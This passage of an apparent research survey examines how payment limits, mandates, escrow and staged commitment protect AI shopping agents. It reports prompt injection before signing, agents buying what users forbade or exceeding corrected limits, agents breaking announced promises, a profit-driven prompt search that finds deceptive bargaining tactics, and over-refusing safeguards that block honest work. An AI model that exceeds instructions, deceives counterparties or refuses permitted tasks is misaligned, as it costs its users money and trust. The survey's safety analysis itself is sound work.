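| Authorisation | Caps each transfer | Caps the total | Fixes the payee | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited approval | No | No | No | No |
| Approval for an exact amount | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Permit2 signed transfer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Signed transfer, as x402 uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even a cap on the total leaves some freedom. An approval for ten tokens also permits two withdrawals of five.

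An x402 signature fixes the amount and the merchant but doesn't identify the order. If two orders cost the same, a payment for one can pass as payment for the other. In a sample of 26,653 signed payments on the Base blockchain, anyone holding the signature could have submitted 98.7% of them, although the money would still have gone to the named merchant. Each signature covers only one payment, but an agent that can sign freely can keep signing new ones, so whoever controls the key has to limit its total spending.

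Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, lets users approve limits in advance through signed records called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an agent can buy something while the user is away:

1. The agent drafts an open mandate, which contains limits but no particular purchase.
2. The user reviews and approves it on a trusted screen that no language model controls.
3. The agent finds a product and signs a closed mandate for that purchase.
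4. The provider of the payment credential checks the closed mandate against the limits. The merchant does the same for the goods.
5. If both checks pass, the payment goes ahead.

The limits listed in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include an amount range, a total budget, permitted payees, dates, and how often the agent may buy. Ordinary code must check these limits, even if the company checking them also uses a language model. To enforce the budget, the checker has to keep a running total. If a mandate allows two payment methods from different providers that don't share their totals, the agent might be able to spend the budget twice.

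The document is also inconsistent about units. It defines the amount range in cents, but its example sets a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. A program that reads cents as dollars would raise the limit a hundredfold.

AP2 relies on these limits because its designers don't expect to stop prompt injection. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports that AP2's security document calls prevention "infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. But the protocol doesn't guarantee that anyone sets the limits. One of the two sample shopping agents, intended for purchases with the user present, leaves them empty. According to AP2, work on the core specification will continue in FIDO, an industry standards group.

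Banks and card companies are taking different approaches to shopping agents. Visa released a new version of its wallet for agents in November 2026 (PYMNTS, *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents*, 2026). That same month, JPMorgan Chase began blocking agents that shop with card details their users have given them (PYMNTS, *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards*, 2026). An ordinary card number is a standing credential that doesn't show the bank what the customer asked the agent to do. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) describes card networks racing to set the rules while many consumers hesitate to let agents spend.

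### A purchase within the limit that nobody wanted

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The user may have connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier, and that permission is still valid. Since the price is under $30 and the shop is genuine, every cap allows the payment.

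PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that a company's agent can stay within a card's limit and still exceed its purchasing authority. New cards for agents range from single-use cards to cards with a recurring budget. A single-use card reduces this risk, but the agent can still buy the wrong thing with it.

Luitel proposes turning each request into limits that apply only to that task. For the shirt, the limits might allow 15 minutes of searching but no purchases and no transfer of authority to another agent. The user would approve these limits, and the shop would check them before accepting an order. The agent's spending limit for that task would effectively be $0, whatever its wider budget. This works only if someone translates the request correctly and shops take part.

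AP2 could carry some of this information, but a valid mandate may still not reflect what the user wanted. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker can manipulate what the agent reads before anyone signs, so the signature protects a purchase the user didn't want.

It is also unclear who pays for such mistakes. AP2 provides evidence for disputes but doesn't assign the loss. At a November banking conference covered in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July, would generally require such agents to keep records of what they do for users. Luitel notes that the bill wouldn't expressly require records that link the instruction to the purchase across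 all the companies involved.

### Do limits reduce actual losses?

The best available example is the March 2022 theft from the Ronin Network's bridge between blockchains. The network runs the game Axie Infinity. Attackers used five of the nine keys that approve withdrawals and took cryptocurrency that Fortune (2022) valued at about $622 million. *The Axie Infinity hack* (White, 2022) dates the theft to 23 March, six days before Ronin confirmed it.

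In August 2024, a faulty upgrade made unauthorised withdrawals possible again, but this time the bridge limited how much it would release in one transaction. The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024) reports two main withdrawals, about $9.8 million in ether and $2 million in a stablecoin, each the maximum allowed. Ronin stopped the bridge about 40 minutes after the first withdrawal, with more than $850 million still in it, and credited the limit with preventing further damage.

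That is encouraging but weak evidence. The people who took the money were white hats, who look for security flaws without meaning to steal, and they returned it for a $500,000 reward. They might have returned a larger sum too. A per-transaction limit also doesn't stop someone from withdrawing again, and it is unclear whether another safeguard prevented further withdrawals or the white hats chose to stop.

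Quick detection probably mattered as much as the limit. At $11.8 million every 40 minutes, a thief would have needed about two days to take the remaining $850 million, so the limit would not have protected any of it if Ronin had taken six days to respond, as it did in 2022.

Banks have long capped card payments and transfers, but no public figures seem to isolate how much money these caps save. Comparing customers with high and low limits wouldn't give a reliable estimate, because a bank may set lower limits for the customers it considers most at risk.

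## Weighing lower losses against task performance

An agent that refuses to make any payments can't be cheated, but it also can't buy anything. A milder safeguard is worth having if the losses it prevents during attacks outweigh the legitimate work it slows or stops.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Benign task success | Share of tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking |
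| Success under attack | Share of the owner's tasks it still completes during an attack |
| Average loss | Total losses divided by the number of attacked tasks |
| Worst loss | The most a single task can cost |
| Delay | Extra time an honest deal takes |
| Human time | Minutes people spend approving, checking and repairing |
| Honest deals wrongly stopped | Share of sound deals the safeguard blocks |

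Researchers often report only how many attacks succeed, which can make a nearly useless agent look safe. In tests of *CT0* (2026), a language model for cybersecurity, a fixed text filter stopped all 64 attacks on an agent, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 tasks under attack, compared with 42 without the filter.

A low rate of false alarms can also mislead. *BAGEN* (2026) tests whether models can tell when to give up on a task. On one set of search tasks, GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms in 324 chances, but it also stopped none of the 41 runs that failed.

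Evaluations should report success under attack separately from benign success, because the first can fall while the second barely changes. *Kairos* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. On open-ended tasks, the system lowered benign success from 53.3% to 51.7%, but it lowered success under attack from 55.5% to 37.1%. Attackers could therefore stop the agent from completing many tasks even if they couldn't steal anything.

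Even a low rate of wrong refusals can make many tasks fail. If a safeguard wrongly refuses one step in 50 and a task has 20 steps, about a third of benign tasks will hit a refusal. *Ajar* (2026) found two defences that left agents with almost the same amount of unnecessary permission, yet one reduced benign task success by 37 percentage points more than the other.

Success also has to mean that the owner got what they wanted. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated second-hand markets run by agents. When 20 of the 100 agents in a market were instructed to cheat, the platform still recorded 83% of their deals as completed, compared with 86% under ordinary instructions. After an audit rejected deals in which an inspection would have exposed a missing or misdescribed item, the figures fell to 56% and 70%. Deadlines raised the number of deals from 1,457 to 1,921, but they also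 raised the share of completed purchases affected by a seller's false description, missing item or double promise from 14% to 19%.

Human time can cost more than the checks themselves. If a person approves sixteen payments at three minutes each and their time costs $50 an hour, the approvals cost $40. One well-placed approval may do more good. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a company that mistakenly sets its agent's spending limit at $20,000, then corrects it to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it signs a deal above the new limit. A confirmation just before signing would have caught this.

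### Comparing safeguards without a single score

Some researchers combine these measures into one number. *AgentSys* (2026) multiplies benign task success by the share of attacks that fail. One detector in its tests had 40.6% benign success and stopped 93.2% of attacks, for a score of 37.9. A method that marks untrusted text had 59.9% benign success and stopped 64.8%, for a score of 38.8. The scores are nearly equal, but an owner should prefer the detector for an agent that controls $200,000 and the other method for one that looks up train times.

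Which model ranks best can also depend on how the score is weighted. Chen and colleagues estimated the share of each model's spending that was wasted, separately for payment tasks and research. Claude Fable 5.2 had the lowest overall waste when payment tasks made up less than about 83% of spending. GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest between 83% and 97%, and GPT-6 Astra had the lowest above 97%.

The owner can avoid choosing weights too early by plotting each safeguard's benign task success against its average loss under attack. A safeguard is dominated if another is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The owner can discard a dominated safeguard however they weigh the two measures, provided no other measure favours it. For example, one guard in the *CT0* tests let 4 of 64 attacks through and completed 13 of 32 benign tasks. Another let 2 attacks through and completed 22 tasks,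 so these figures give no reason to choose the first.

The same method works for choosing a model. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *E-Commerce Bench*, had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, starting with ¥100,000. About a quarter of the suppliers were fraudulent. On final assets and the share of purchasing money that went to fraudulent suppliers, only four models were undominated:

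| Model | Average final assets | Spending that went to fraudulent suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | 18.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | 3.5% |
| GLM 5.2 (high) | ¥301,000 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ¥259,000 | 0.1% |

Each of the other 14 models earned less and lost a larger share to fraud than at least one of these. The boundary is rough because each model had only five runs, and the fraud figures varied widely between runs. The frauds were also mild enough that a busy shop could absorb the losses. Suppliers typically overcharged, sent defective stock or delivered 60% to 70% of an order. If they had taken full payment and sent nothing, GPT-5.6 Sol might not have come first.

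Adding more of the same safeguard can also produce a dominated choice. *MESA* (2026) studied which messages between agents to monitor. After a certain point, inspecting more messages blocked more honest work without stopping any more attacks.

### The break-even rule

To choose among the remaining safeguards, the owner needs an estimate of how often attacks happen. Suppose a safeguard costs *c* on an honest task and saves *s* on an attacked one, and the probability of an attack is *p*. On average it costs (1 − *p*)*c* and saves *ps*, so it pays when

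*p* > *c* / (*c* + *s*)

Paying for the $10,000 purchase in sixteen parts requires fifteen extra checks at $2 each, so *c* is $30. Splitting the payment also cuts the most a supplier can take by disappearing from $10,000 to $625, so *s* is $9,375. Staging therefore saves money on average if the chance of cheating is above about 0.3%, or one supplier in 313.

That threshold is low, but it rises once *c* includes every cost to honest deals, as it should. For instance, if each check wrongly rejects 1% of good deliveries, about 15% of honest deals fail. If the buyer would have gained $1,000 from each of those deals, the failures add $149 to *c* and raise the threshold to 1.9%.

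### Average losses, bad cases and hard ceilings

The break-even rule uses average losses, which can hide a rare disaster. Compare two safeguards with the same average loss:

| | Loses $500 in 4% of deals | Loses $10,000 in 0.2% of deals |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all deals | $20 | $20 |
| Average over the worst 5% | $400 | $400 |
| Average over the worst 1% | $500 | $2,000 |
| Largest loss | $500 | $10,000 |

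The middle rows show *conditional value at risk*, the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases. It differs between the two safeguards only if that share is small enough. The worst 5% of cases include every loss either safeguard allows, so the average is the same for both.

Average loss is a reasonable guide for a company that makes thousands of small, unrelated purchases and can absorb any one loss. Conditional value at risk is better if a few bad deals in the same month would cause trouble, but it needs much more data. In a test of 200 deals, the 0.2% disaster would not occur two times in three.

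Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, apply a related measure to individual actions:

1. Before the agent acts, the system samples several possible outcomes.
2. It gives each one a risk score, using fixed rules and a language model.
3. It averages the worst scores, giving the highest ones the most weight.
4. It lets the action through only if the result fits within what remains of a risk budget for the whole task.

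A risky early step leaves less of the budget for later steps. With Llama 3 70B, an old model, the method cut the success rate of attacks hidden in outside content from 45.5% to 14.0%. The agent completed 58.3% of benign tasks with the method and 55.5% without it. Attacks placed directly in the user's request still succeeded 43.5% of the time. The budget is based on estimates, so an outcome whose harm the system underestimates can still cause a large loss.

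A hard ceiling is the right choice for a loss the owner couldn't survive. It needs no estimate of probability, but a program must enforce it before the money goes out, and some of the tools Khan tested failed to do this.

A ceiling is also the safest choice against an adaptive adversary, because the attack rate *p* depends on the safeguard. Suppose a fraud costs $1,000 to set up. It earns $9,000 if the buyer prepays $10,000, but loses $375 if the buyer prepays only $625. A company that pays in stages may therefore see fraud in only 0.1% of its deals. If it compares that figure with the 0.3% threshold and drops the stages, fraud becomes profitable again. The rule requires the attack rate the company would face without the safeguard, which it usually can't observe. Profit-driven red teaming, in which testers reward attackers for what they extract, can at least show how much attackers can still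 take with a safeguard in place.

### Four safeguards on one purchase

The table applies each safeguard to the $10,000 purchase. Several figures are assumptions: each delivery and inspection takes two days, a check costs $2, escrow costs 0.5% of completed deals, and the rate limit allows $625 at once and refills at $50 an hour. The ladder starts at $100, and each order is 25% larger than the last. Delays and costs are in addition to those of a single prepayment.

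| Safeguard | Most a supplier can take by not delivering | Extra delay | Extra cost if honest | What someone must verify | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one prepayment) | $10,000 | None | None | Nothing before payment | Sending nothing |
| Laddering, 15 orders | $1,819 | 28 days | $28 | Each order, and who supplied it | Delivering until the largest order |
| Tranches, 16 payments | $625 | 30 days | $30 | Each delivery before the next payment | Worthless goods that pass inspection |
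| Escrow, one payment | $0 | None | $50 | The goods, and the escrow holder | A fooled or bribed evaluator |
| Rate limit, 16 payments | $2,500 | 8 days | Almost none | That the first delivery arrived on time | A false delivery notice |

The $2,500 figure for the rate limit holds only if the owner notices after two days that the first delivery is missing and stops the payments. If a supplier fools every check, it gets the whole $10,000 under any of the four.

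Delay matters more than the price of the checks. If each day of delay costs the buyer $10, the break-even risk for tranches rises from 0.3% to 3.4%. At the same daily cost, the break-even risk is 3.6% for laddering (assuming the supplier takes the largest order), 1.1% for the rate limit and 0.5% for escrow. These thresholds compare each safeguard with a single prepayment, not with the other safeguards.

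Escrow looks best here, but the buyer's own agent can defeat it by confirming a delivery that hasn't arrived. Agents in *BazaarBench* made this mistake under ordinary instructions. Across three simulated markets, they closed or tried to close 458 deals before the goods had arrived or the buyer had inspected them. The simulation had no escrow, but the same mistake would release an escrowed payment.

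Staged commitment fails if the buyer can't tell which supplier sold a defective item. In Fan and colleagues' simulated shops, defective goods from one supplier were stocked together with sound goods from others, and no message identified the source. Of 1,141 agreements with fraudulent suppliers, 943 were for an item that the agent bought from the same supplier at least twice.

### Which combinations add protection

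Two safeguards protect better than one if the failure that defeats one leaves the other working. Suppose the buyer pays in sixteen tranches, and one cheat in five has a trick that always gets past the inspecting model. The next table shows how much a cheat who sends worthless goods takes on average under these assumptions.

| Change to the sixteen tranches | Average amount taken |
|---|---|
| None | $2,500 |
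| The same model inspects everything twice | $2,500 |
| Payments start at $100 and grow | $2,080 |
| Each tranche goes through escrow | $2,000 |
| A different kind of inspector also checks, and misses one cheat in five independently | $1,000 |
| A cap of $2,500 applies until a person has opened a box | $1,000 |
| Escrow, the different inspector and the cap together | $100 |

Growing payments and escrow both reduce what the buyer loses before the first check, so they duplicate much of what tranches already do, and they don't help once the inspector is fooled. The cap still helps in that case, and it requires one human review instead of sixteen. A cap in the wallet also protects against the buyer's own agent, which could otherwise ignore the tranches and send everything at once.

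*Trident* (2026) tests a safeguard that can duplicate the protection of user review. Its system can cap how many bits of information untrusted content contributes to an agent's decisions. In replays of recorded runs with GPT-4.1, a 32-bit cap cut attack success from 4.1% to 3.1% and task success under attack from 54.2% to 49.0%. That is about five lost tasks for each attack stopped, so the cap is worthwhile only if the harm from a successful attack is more than about five times the value of a completed task. When a user reviewed the agent's requests, no attack succeeded even without a cap, so the cap would have lowered task success without preventing any of these attacks.

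Safeguards can also interfere with each other. A $500 daily cap blocks a $625 tranche, and a rate limit can delay a payment past an escrow deadline. False alarms also add up. If three safeguards each wrongly stop 5% of honest deals and their errors are independent, together they will stop about 14%.

### The Organizational Control Layer experiments

*Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of checks on agents that sell goods. A selling agent negotiated with 50 simulated buyers, some of whom made extremely low offers, tried to obtain private data or tried to take over the seller's role. The seller's lowest acceptable price was 90, the buyer could pay at most 120, and the seller opened at 180. Each negotiation had a limit of ten rounds.

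The control layer is a program between the agent and the market. It works as follows:

1. The selling agent proposes a reply or a price.
2. The program checks whether the agent has the authority to do this and whether the proposal breaks a fixed rule.
3. It approves the proposal, revises it, blocks it or escalates it. If the price is below 90, for example, the program changes it to 90.
4. It checks any revised proposal again before sending it, and records what happened.

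In the tests, escalated cases went to the automatic reviser instead of a person. The table gives the results with GPT-5.4-mini.

| | No control | With control |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 94% | 96% |
| Negotiations in which the seller broke a rule | 88% | 0% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal with no broken rule | 12% | 96% |
| Average rounds | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| Average seller reward | 26.95 | 18.39 |

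The seller's reward fell by 32%. This figure overstates the performance lost to control, because the uncontrolled agent's reward includes deals that broke the rules. The effect also varied by model. The reward fell from 22.71 to 18.24 with Gemini 3.1 but rose from 19.72 to 21.67 with Qwen 3.5.

Revising proposals mattered as much as blocking them. In a separate run with Qwen-plus, blocking alone prevented every violation, but only 60% of negotiations reached a valid deal. Adding revision raised this to 94% and cut the average length from 8.5 rounds to 3.1. A rival system, ToolGuard, which let the model rewrite a rejected proposal once, also had no violations. It reached valid deals in 92% of negotiations, compared with 88% for the control layer in that run, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

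An adaptive adversary may be able to exploit revision. A buyer who can talk the agent into any price below 90 will get the goods for 90, the lowest price the seller accepts. Shi and colleagues haven't tested buyers who do this.

The count of zero violations also covers only the rules written into the program. Later tests gave the seller a deliberately weak prompt and used a language model to check for a wider range of violations, such as promises to share payment details. With only the fixed rules in place, violations occurred in more than half of the negotiations with hostile buyers. Shi and colleagues had the system propose new rules based on its failures, and three of the 26 groups of proposed rules passed their tests.

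| Selling agent and rules | Violations with hostile buyers | False blocks with honest buyers | Valid deals overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-plus, fixed rules only | 57.0% | 0% | 54.4% |
| Qwen-plus, plus all 26 new rules | 28.9% | 13.3% | 46.7% |
| Qwen-plus, plus the 3 that passed | 31.1% | 0% | 57.8% |
| Claude, fixed rules only | 52.8% | 0% | 41.7% |
| Claude, plus all 26 new rules | 30.6% | 16.7% | 23.3% |
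| Claude, plus the 3 that passed | 25.0% | 0% | 46.7% |

With Claude, using all 26 rules was worse on every measure than using only three. With Qwen-plus, adding the other 23 rules prevented slightly more violations but blocked about one honest negotiation in eight. Testing each rule on honest buyers before adopting it was therefore well worthwhile.

Shi and colleagues also tested the control layer under different market conditions, with 50 negotiations in each. When the seller's minimum was 115 and the buyer's maximum 120, the share of deals within both sides' limits fell from 92% to 88%. When the seller opened at 260, the share fell from 80% to 68%. When the two sides had only four rounds to agree, it rose from 44% to 54%. Differences this small could be due to chance, but they fit the idea that strict rules reduce performance most where there is little room to agree.

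### When caution costs more than it saves

Staging can lose the buyer a discount that requires immediate payment. Suppose the supplier takes $1,000 off the price if the buyer pays in full today. Staging then costs the buyer $1,030 in an honest deal, instead of $30. In a fraud, it saves $8,375 instead of $9,375, because the single payment is now $9,000. The break-even risk rises to about 11%, so at a 5% risk the buyer does better on average by paying at once. But fraudsters also use deadlines, and some of the fake suppliers in *E-Commerce Bench* invented urgency to close a deal. A buyer who judges from the deadline that the risk is above 11% should decline the discount. Putting the full price into escrow that day might secure the discount without the risk.

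Fixed costs can make many small stages worse than not staging at all. If every delivery costs $40 to ship and the risk of fraud is 5%, sixteen deliveries have an expected cost of $672, including checks and fraud losses, compared with $542 for a single prepayment. The stage-count formula gives about four stages, which would have an expected cost of $287.

Some work has no value until it is complete, so stopping it just before the end wastes everything spent on it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, gave an agent 24 tasks with a fixed budget of $0.10 each. The agent completed 13, and the cap interrupted nine others after it had reached nine of the ten milestones in each. When the budget could rise to $0.13 and then $0.16 as a program verified progress, the agent completed 22. Average spending rose from about $0.10 to $0.11 per task, but the cost per completed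 task fell from $0.18 to $0.12. The larger budget alone might explain the improvement, since Zhang and colleagues didn't test a fixed cap of $0.16.

In tests with no attacker, a fixed limit on consecutive tool calls interrupted all 60 longer workflows. A version that applied the limit only when the conversation was growing suspiciously fast interrupted none of them, and the full set of safeguards still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. An owner can therefore sometimes keep the protection and lose less work by changing what triggers a limit.

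Holding back cash can also limit growth. Three models in *E-Commerce Bench* never let their bank balance fall below ¥15,000, and they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. The two highest earners kept the smallest average balances of the 14 models that never went bankrupt. But GPT-5.5, which came third, went bankrupt in two of its five runs, both times on day 17, before any revenue had reached its account.

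Finally, an honest supplier may turn down a buyer who seems to distrust it. Suppose 95 of 100 suppliers are honest, and 30% of those reject payment in sixteen parts because they have easier customers. If each rejection loses the buyer a $1,000 gain, staging costs about $300 more per honest supplier, and the break-even risk rises from 0.3% to about 3.4%. The cheats have less reason to leave, since even one $625 payment is more than they would earn elsewhere. If all five stay, they make up 7% of the remaining suppliers instead of 5%. A buyer could reduce this problem by offering escrow, which also assures the supplier that the money is there.

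## Whether agents can learn to commit cautiously

Paying every supplier in stages takes time and money even when the supplier is honest. An agent that could judge how much to risk with each supplier would avoid much of that delay and expense. Researchers have tested and trained agents on parts of this skill, mostly in simple games.

### What would count as learned caution

Suppose an agent may order up to $10,000 at a time from any supplier. It has learned to commit cautiously if it does four things:

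1. It orders less from an unknown supplier than from one with a good record.
2. It orders more as evidence of good conduct accumulates, and an inspected delivery counts for more than a friendly conversation.
3. It stops, or goes back to small orders, after a breach.
4. It still completes most of the deals on offer from honest suppliers.

Each of these tests is easy to fake on its own. An agent that refuses every deal never pays a supplier after a breach, and one that always pays in full never turns away an honest supplier. The same agent therefore has to pass all four tests, with goods and tricks it didn't see in training. The tester should also change one thing at a time. An agent that orders $100 of goods from an unknown supplier might be acting cautiously, or it might order $100 from everyone. To find out, the tester can give the same supplier a long record of good deliveries and see whether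 the order grows.

### How untrained models behave

In an investment game, one player decides how much of a budget to hand to another. The money multiplies, and the second player chooses how much to give back. *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 36 versions of the first player's choice. The table shows the average share of the budget each model handed over.

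| Model | $10 budget | $1,000 budget | $100,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 79% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58% | 42% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 65% | 75% |

Only Gemini became much more careful as the stakes rose. The models are old, and the money was imaginary. The game also tests trust rather than staged commitment, because the model makes only one decision and cannot start small and commit more later.

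Buyl and colleagues also found that small talk before a test made all three models easier to persuade, even though the arguments stayed the same. The models' answers to a questionnaire about trust had little correlation, or even a negative one, with their behavior, so asking an agent whether it trusts a supplier is a poor way to predict what it will risk.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) changed the stakes in a ten-round prisoners' dilemma by multiplying every penalty by one of ten numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000. It ran 10,000 games with five models. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27% to 91% of rounds, depending on the scale, although standard theory predicts no change because the better choice stays the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 varied only between 37% and 45%.

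Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and cooperated when they were large, so it was most exposed when it had the most to lose. But the five models' behavior changed most when the penalties were fractions, and raising the stakes from normal to very large had no consistent effect, so the models may have been reacting to how the numbers looked.

Surprisingly, all five models also cooperated more at the two smallest scales when the prompt told them they were selfish than when it told them they were cooperative. Qwen3-235B and Grok did this at every scale. An owner who adds "be careful with strangers" to a prompt therefore has reason to check how the agent behaves. The stakes never changed within a game, so this experiment doesn't test staging either.

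*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models break their promises. In each of ten rounds, five agents planned privately, announced what they would do and then acted. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness. In groups of identical agents, the rate of broken promises varied by game, from 0% to 62% for Claude Opus 4.6, 15% to 97% for GPT-5.2 and 10% to 99% for Llama 4 Maverick.

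Llama did badly when it played with other models. In one game, five diners split a bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive meal while the others order the cheap one. The other agents announced that they would order the cheap meal, Llama did the same, and the others then ordered the expensive one. A single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned 0.82 a round, compared with 2.37 for the others. Among four Claude agents it earned 0.02, compared with 2.62. These gaps lasted all ten rounds, although Llama could see every broken promise. It did even worse when it spoke last, because by then it had heard and believed more false announcements.

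Ratings can mislead in the other direction too. When Claude and GPT played together, both soon began to announce honestly that they would order the expensive meal. Their trust ratings of each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, though both kept defecting every round. A high rating meant that an agent was predictable, which doesn't make that agent safe to prepay. The agents couldn't change the stakes, so the study tests trust in promises and whether agents react to a breach.

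*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest to staging, because its players contribute money in small parts and can stop at any time. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and everyone then sees all the contributions. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a known probability.

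The group does best on average by contributing nothing if that probability is below one half, and exactly 120, or 20 each, if it is above. Four of the five models contributed about 20 each at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, although this could only cost them money. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered reduced these zero-risk contributions to almost nothing for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but both still contributed about 20 at a 10% risk. When asked separately which strategy paid better, these two models and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, but then played as before.

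Huynh and colleagues also placed each model with five partners that never contributed. The target was out of reach, so every unit the model contributed was wasted. An agent can't know this at first, but it can stop contributing after a few rounds in which its partners give nothing.

| Model | Units paid while the target still looked possible | Units paid after it had become impossible |
|---|---|---|
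| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 11.1 |

Staging limits a loss only if the agent uses the chance to stop. Claude lost about a fifth of its 40 units, while Grok lost more than three quarters. Some of the late payments may have resulted from arithmetic mistakes, because the models had to add up the pool themselves.

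Agents can also fail by staying suspicious for too long. In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, they cooperated less when they could see more of the past. In the prisoners' dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of rounds when it could see the last two, but in only 21% when it could see the last 80. One early defection stayed in view and kept provoking retaliation. Replacing the visible history with an invented record of cooperation of the same length largely restored cooperation, so the length of the text wasn't the main cause. A buyer's agent with a perfect memory might similarly refuse a good supplier over one late parcel from last year.

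These studies mostly used small or older models. GPT-6 Astra, which avoided every trap in Chen and colleagues' payment tests, might do better. None of the studies let an agent choose how quickly the stakes rise.

### An opponent that cares only about profit

A model that bargains well against ordinary opponents may still lose badly to one that has practised against it. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, published in March, measured how badly. Their attacker is always GPT-5.2, and a search program looks for the prompt that earns it the most:

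1. The program starts with a few prompts for the attacker and creates three variants of each.
2. Each variant plays several games against the target, which never changes.
3. The program calculates the attacker's average profit with each variant.
4. It keeps the four most profitable variants and creates three new ones from each.
5. After five rounds of this, it returns the best prompt.

The program keeps any tactic that raises profit and never reads what the attacker says, so it doesn't need a list of known attacks or a judge to decide what counts as deception.

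In the main game, two players divide 100 units, and each has costs of 30. A deal leaves a surplus of 40 to share. If they don't reach a deal, both get zero. Before the search, the attacker earned about 20, or half the surplus. The table shows averages over 20 games. The last column gives the target's result after it received written rules based on its own failures.

| Target | Attacker before search | Attacker after search | Target without rules | Target with rules |
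|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

The attacker's gain ranged from 18.85 against GPT-5.2 to 44.50 against GPT-OSS-120B. All six targets lost money on average, though they could have broken even by refusing.

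The figures suggest that GPT-5.2 looks the most robust because it refused some offers, and that it was hardly better at bargaining. The two surpluses add up to 40 in any deal, but GPT-5.2's average surplus and its opponent's add up to only 26. If both figures come from the same games, about a third of those games ended without a deal. When GPT-5.2 did agree to a deal, it lost about 20 on average, nearly as much as GPT-OSS-120B.

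The search also worked in an auction, a sale and a joint project. In the sale, the attacker rented a computer chip from GPT-OSS-120B for about 20 on average, although the chip cost the seller 40 to provide.

Few of the winning tactics looked like hacking. The attacker posed as an auditor or invented a deadline. In one game it said the screen displayed the shares the wrong way round, so that an offer of 5 was really 95. In the joint project, where two players needed to raise 100 between them, the attacker claimed the system might lose any commitment after the first, so the target should put in nearly everything at once. This is a direct attack on staging, and an agent that pays in parts only out of habit could fall for it. In all 20 games, GPT-OSS-120B paid the full 100 for a project worth 70 to it.

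### Turning failures into rules

Wang and colleagues then used the failed games to protect the targets. They gave the target model the games in which the target ended below zero, and it wrote a short list of its recurring mistakes. In the auction, where a low bid doesn't produce a loss, they instead used the games in which the attacker won for almost nothing. They put the list at the start of the target's prompt and changed nothing else.

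With the rules, every target made a profit against the same attacker, but none got back to an even split. If all the games before the search ended in deals, the targets were earning between 18 and 20 then, and the rules recovered between 38% (Kimi-K2) and 72% (GPT-OSS-120B) of the damage.

An attacker that notices the rules will look for a way around them. Wang and colleagues reran the search against the protected targets. They report in one sentence, without figures, that the targets still did well in most settings and that a minority needed further rounds of attack and repair. They call this evidence preliminary. The search was also small, with about a dozen new prompts per round, while a criminal with money at stake could try thousands.

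The comparison leaves out honest opponents, so we can't tell whether the rules also made the agents refuse fair offers. Each game is also a single deal of at most ten turns, which leaves out cheats who build trust over several deals. A tester could easily close both gaps by measuring how many honest deals the rules prevent and scoring the attacker on its profit over a series of growing orders.

### Training agents to reciprocate

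Unlike rules in a prompt, reinforcement learning changes the model itself, making actions more likely if they led to high rewards. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that ordinary reinforcement learning teaches agents to be greedy. They trained several small models to maximise their own rewards in three games, and all of them learned to take as much as possible, which left both sides worse off.

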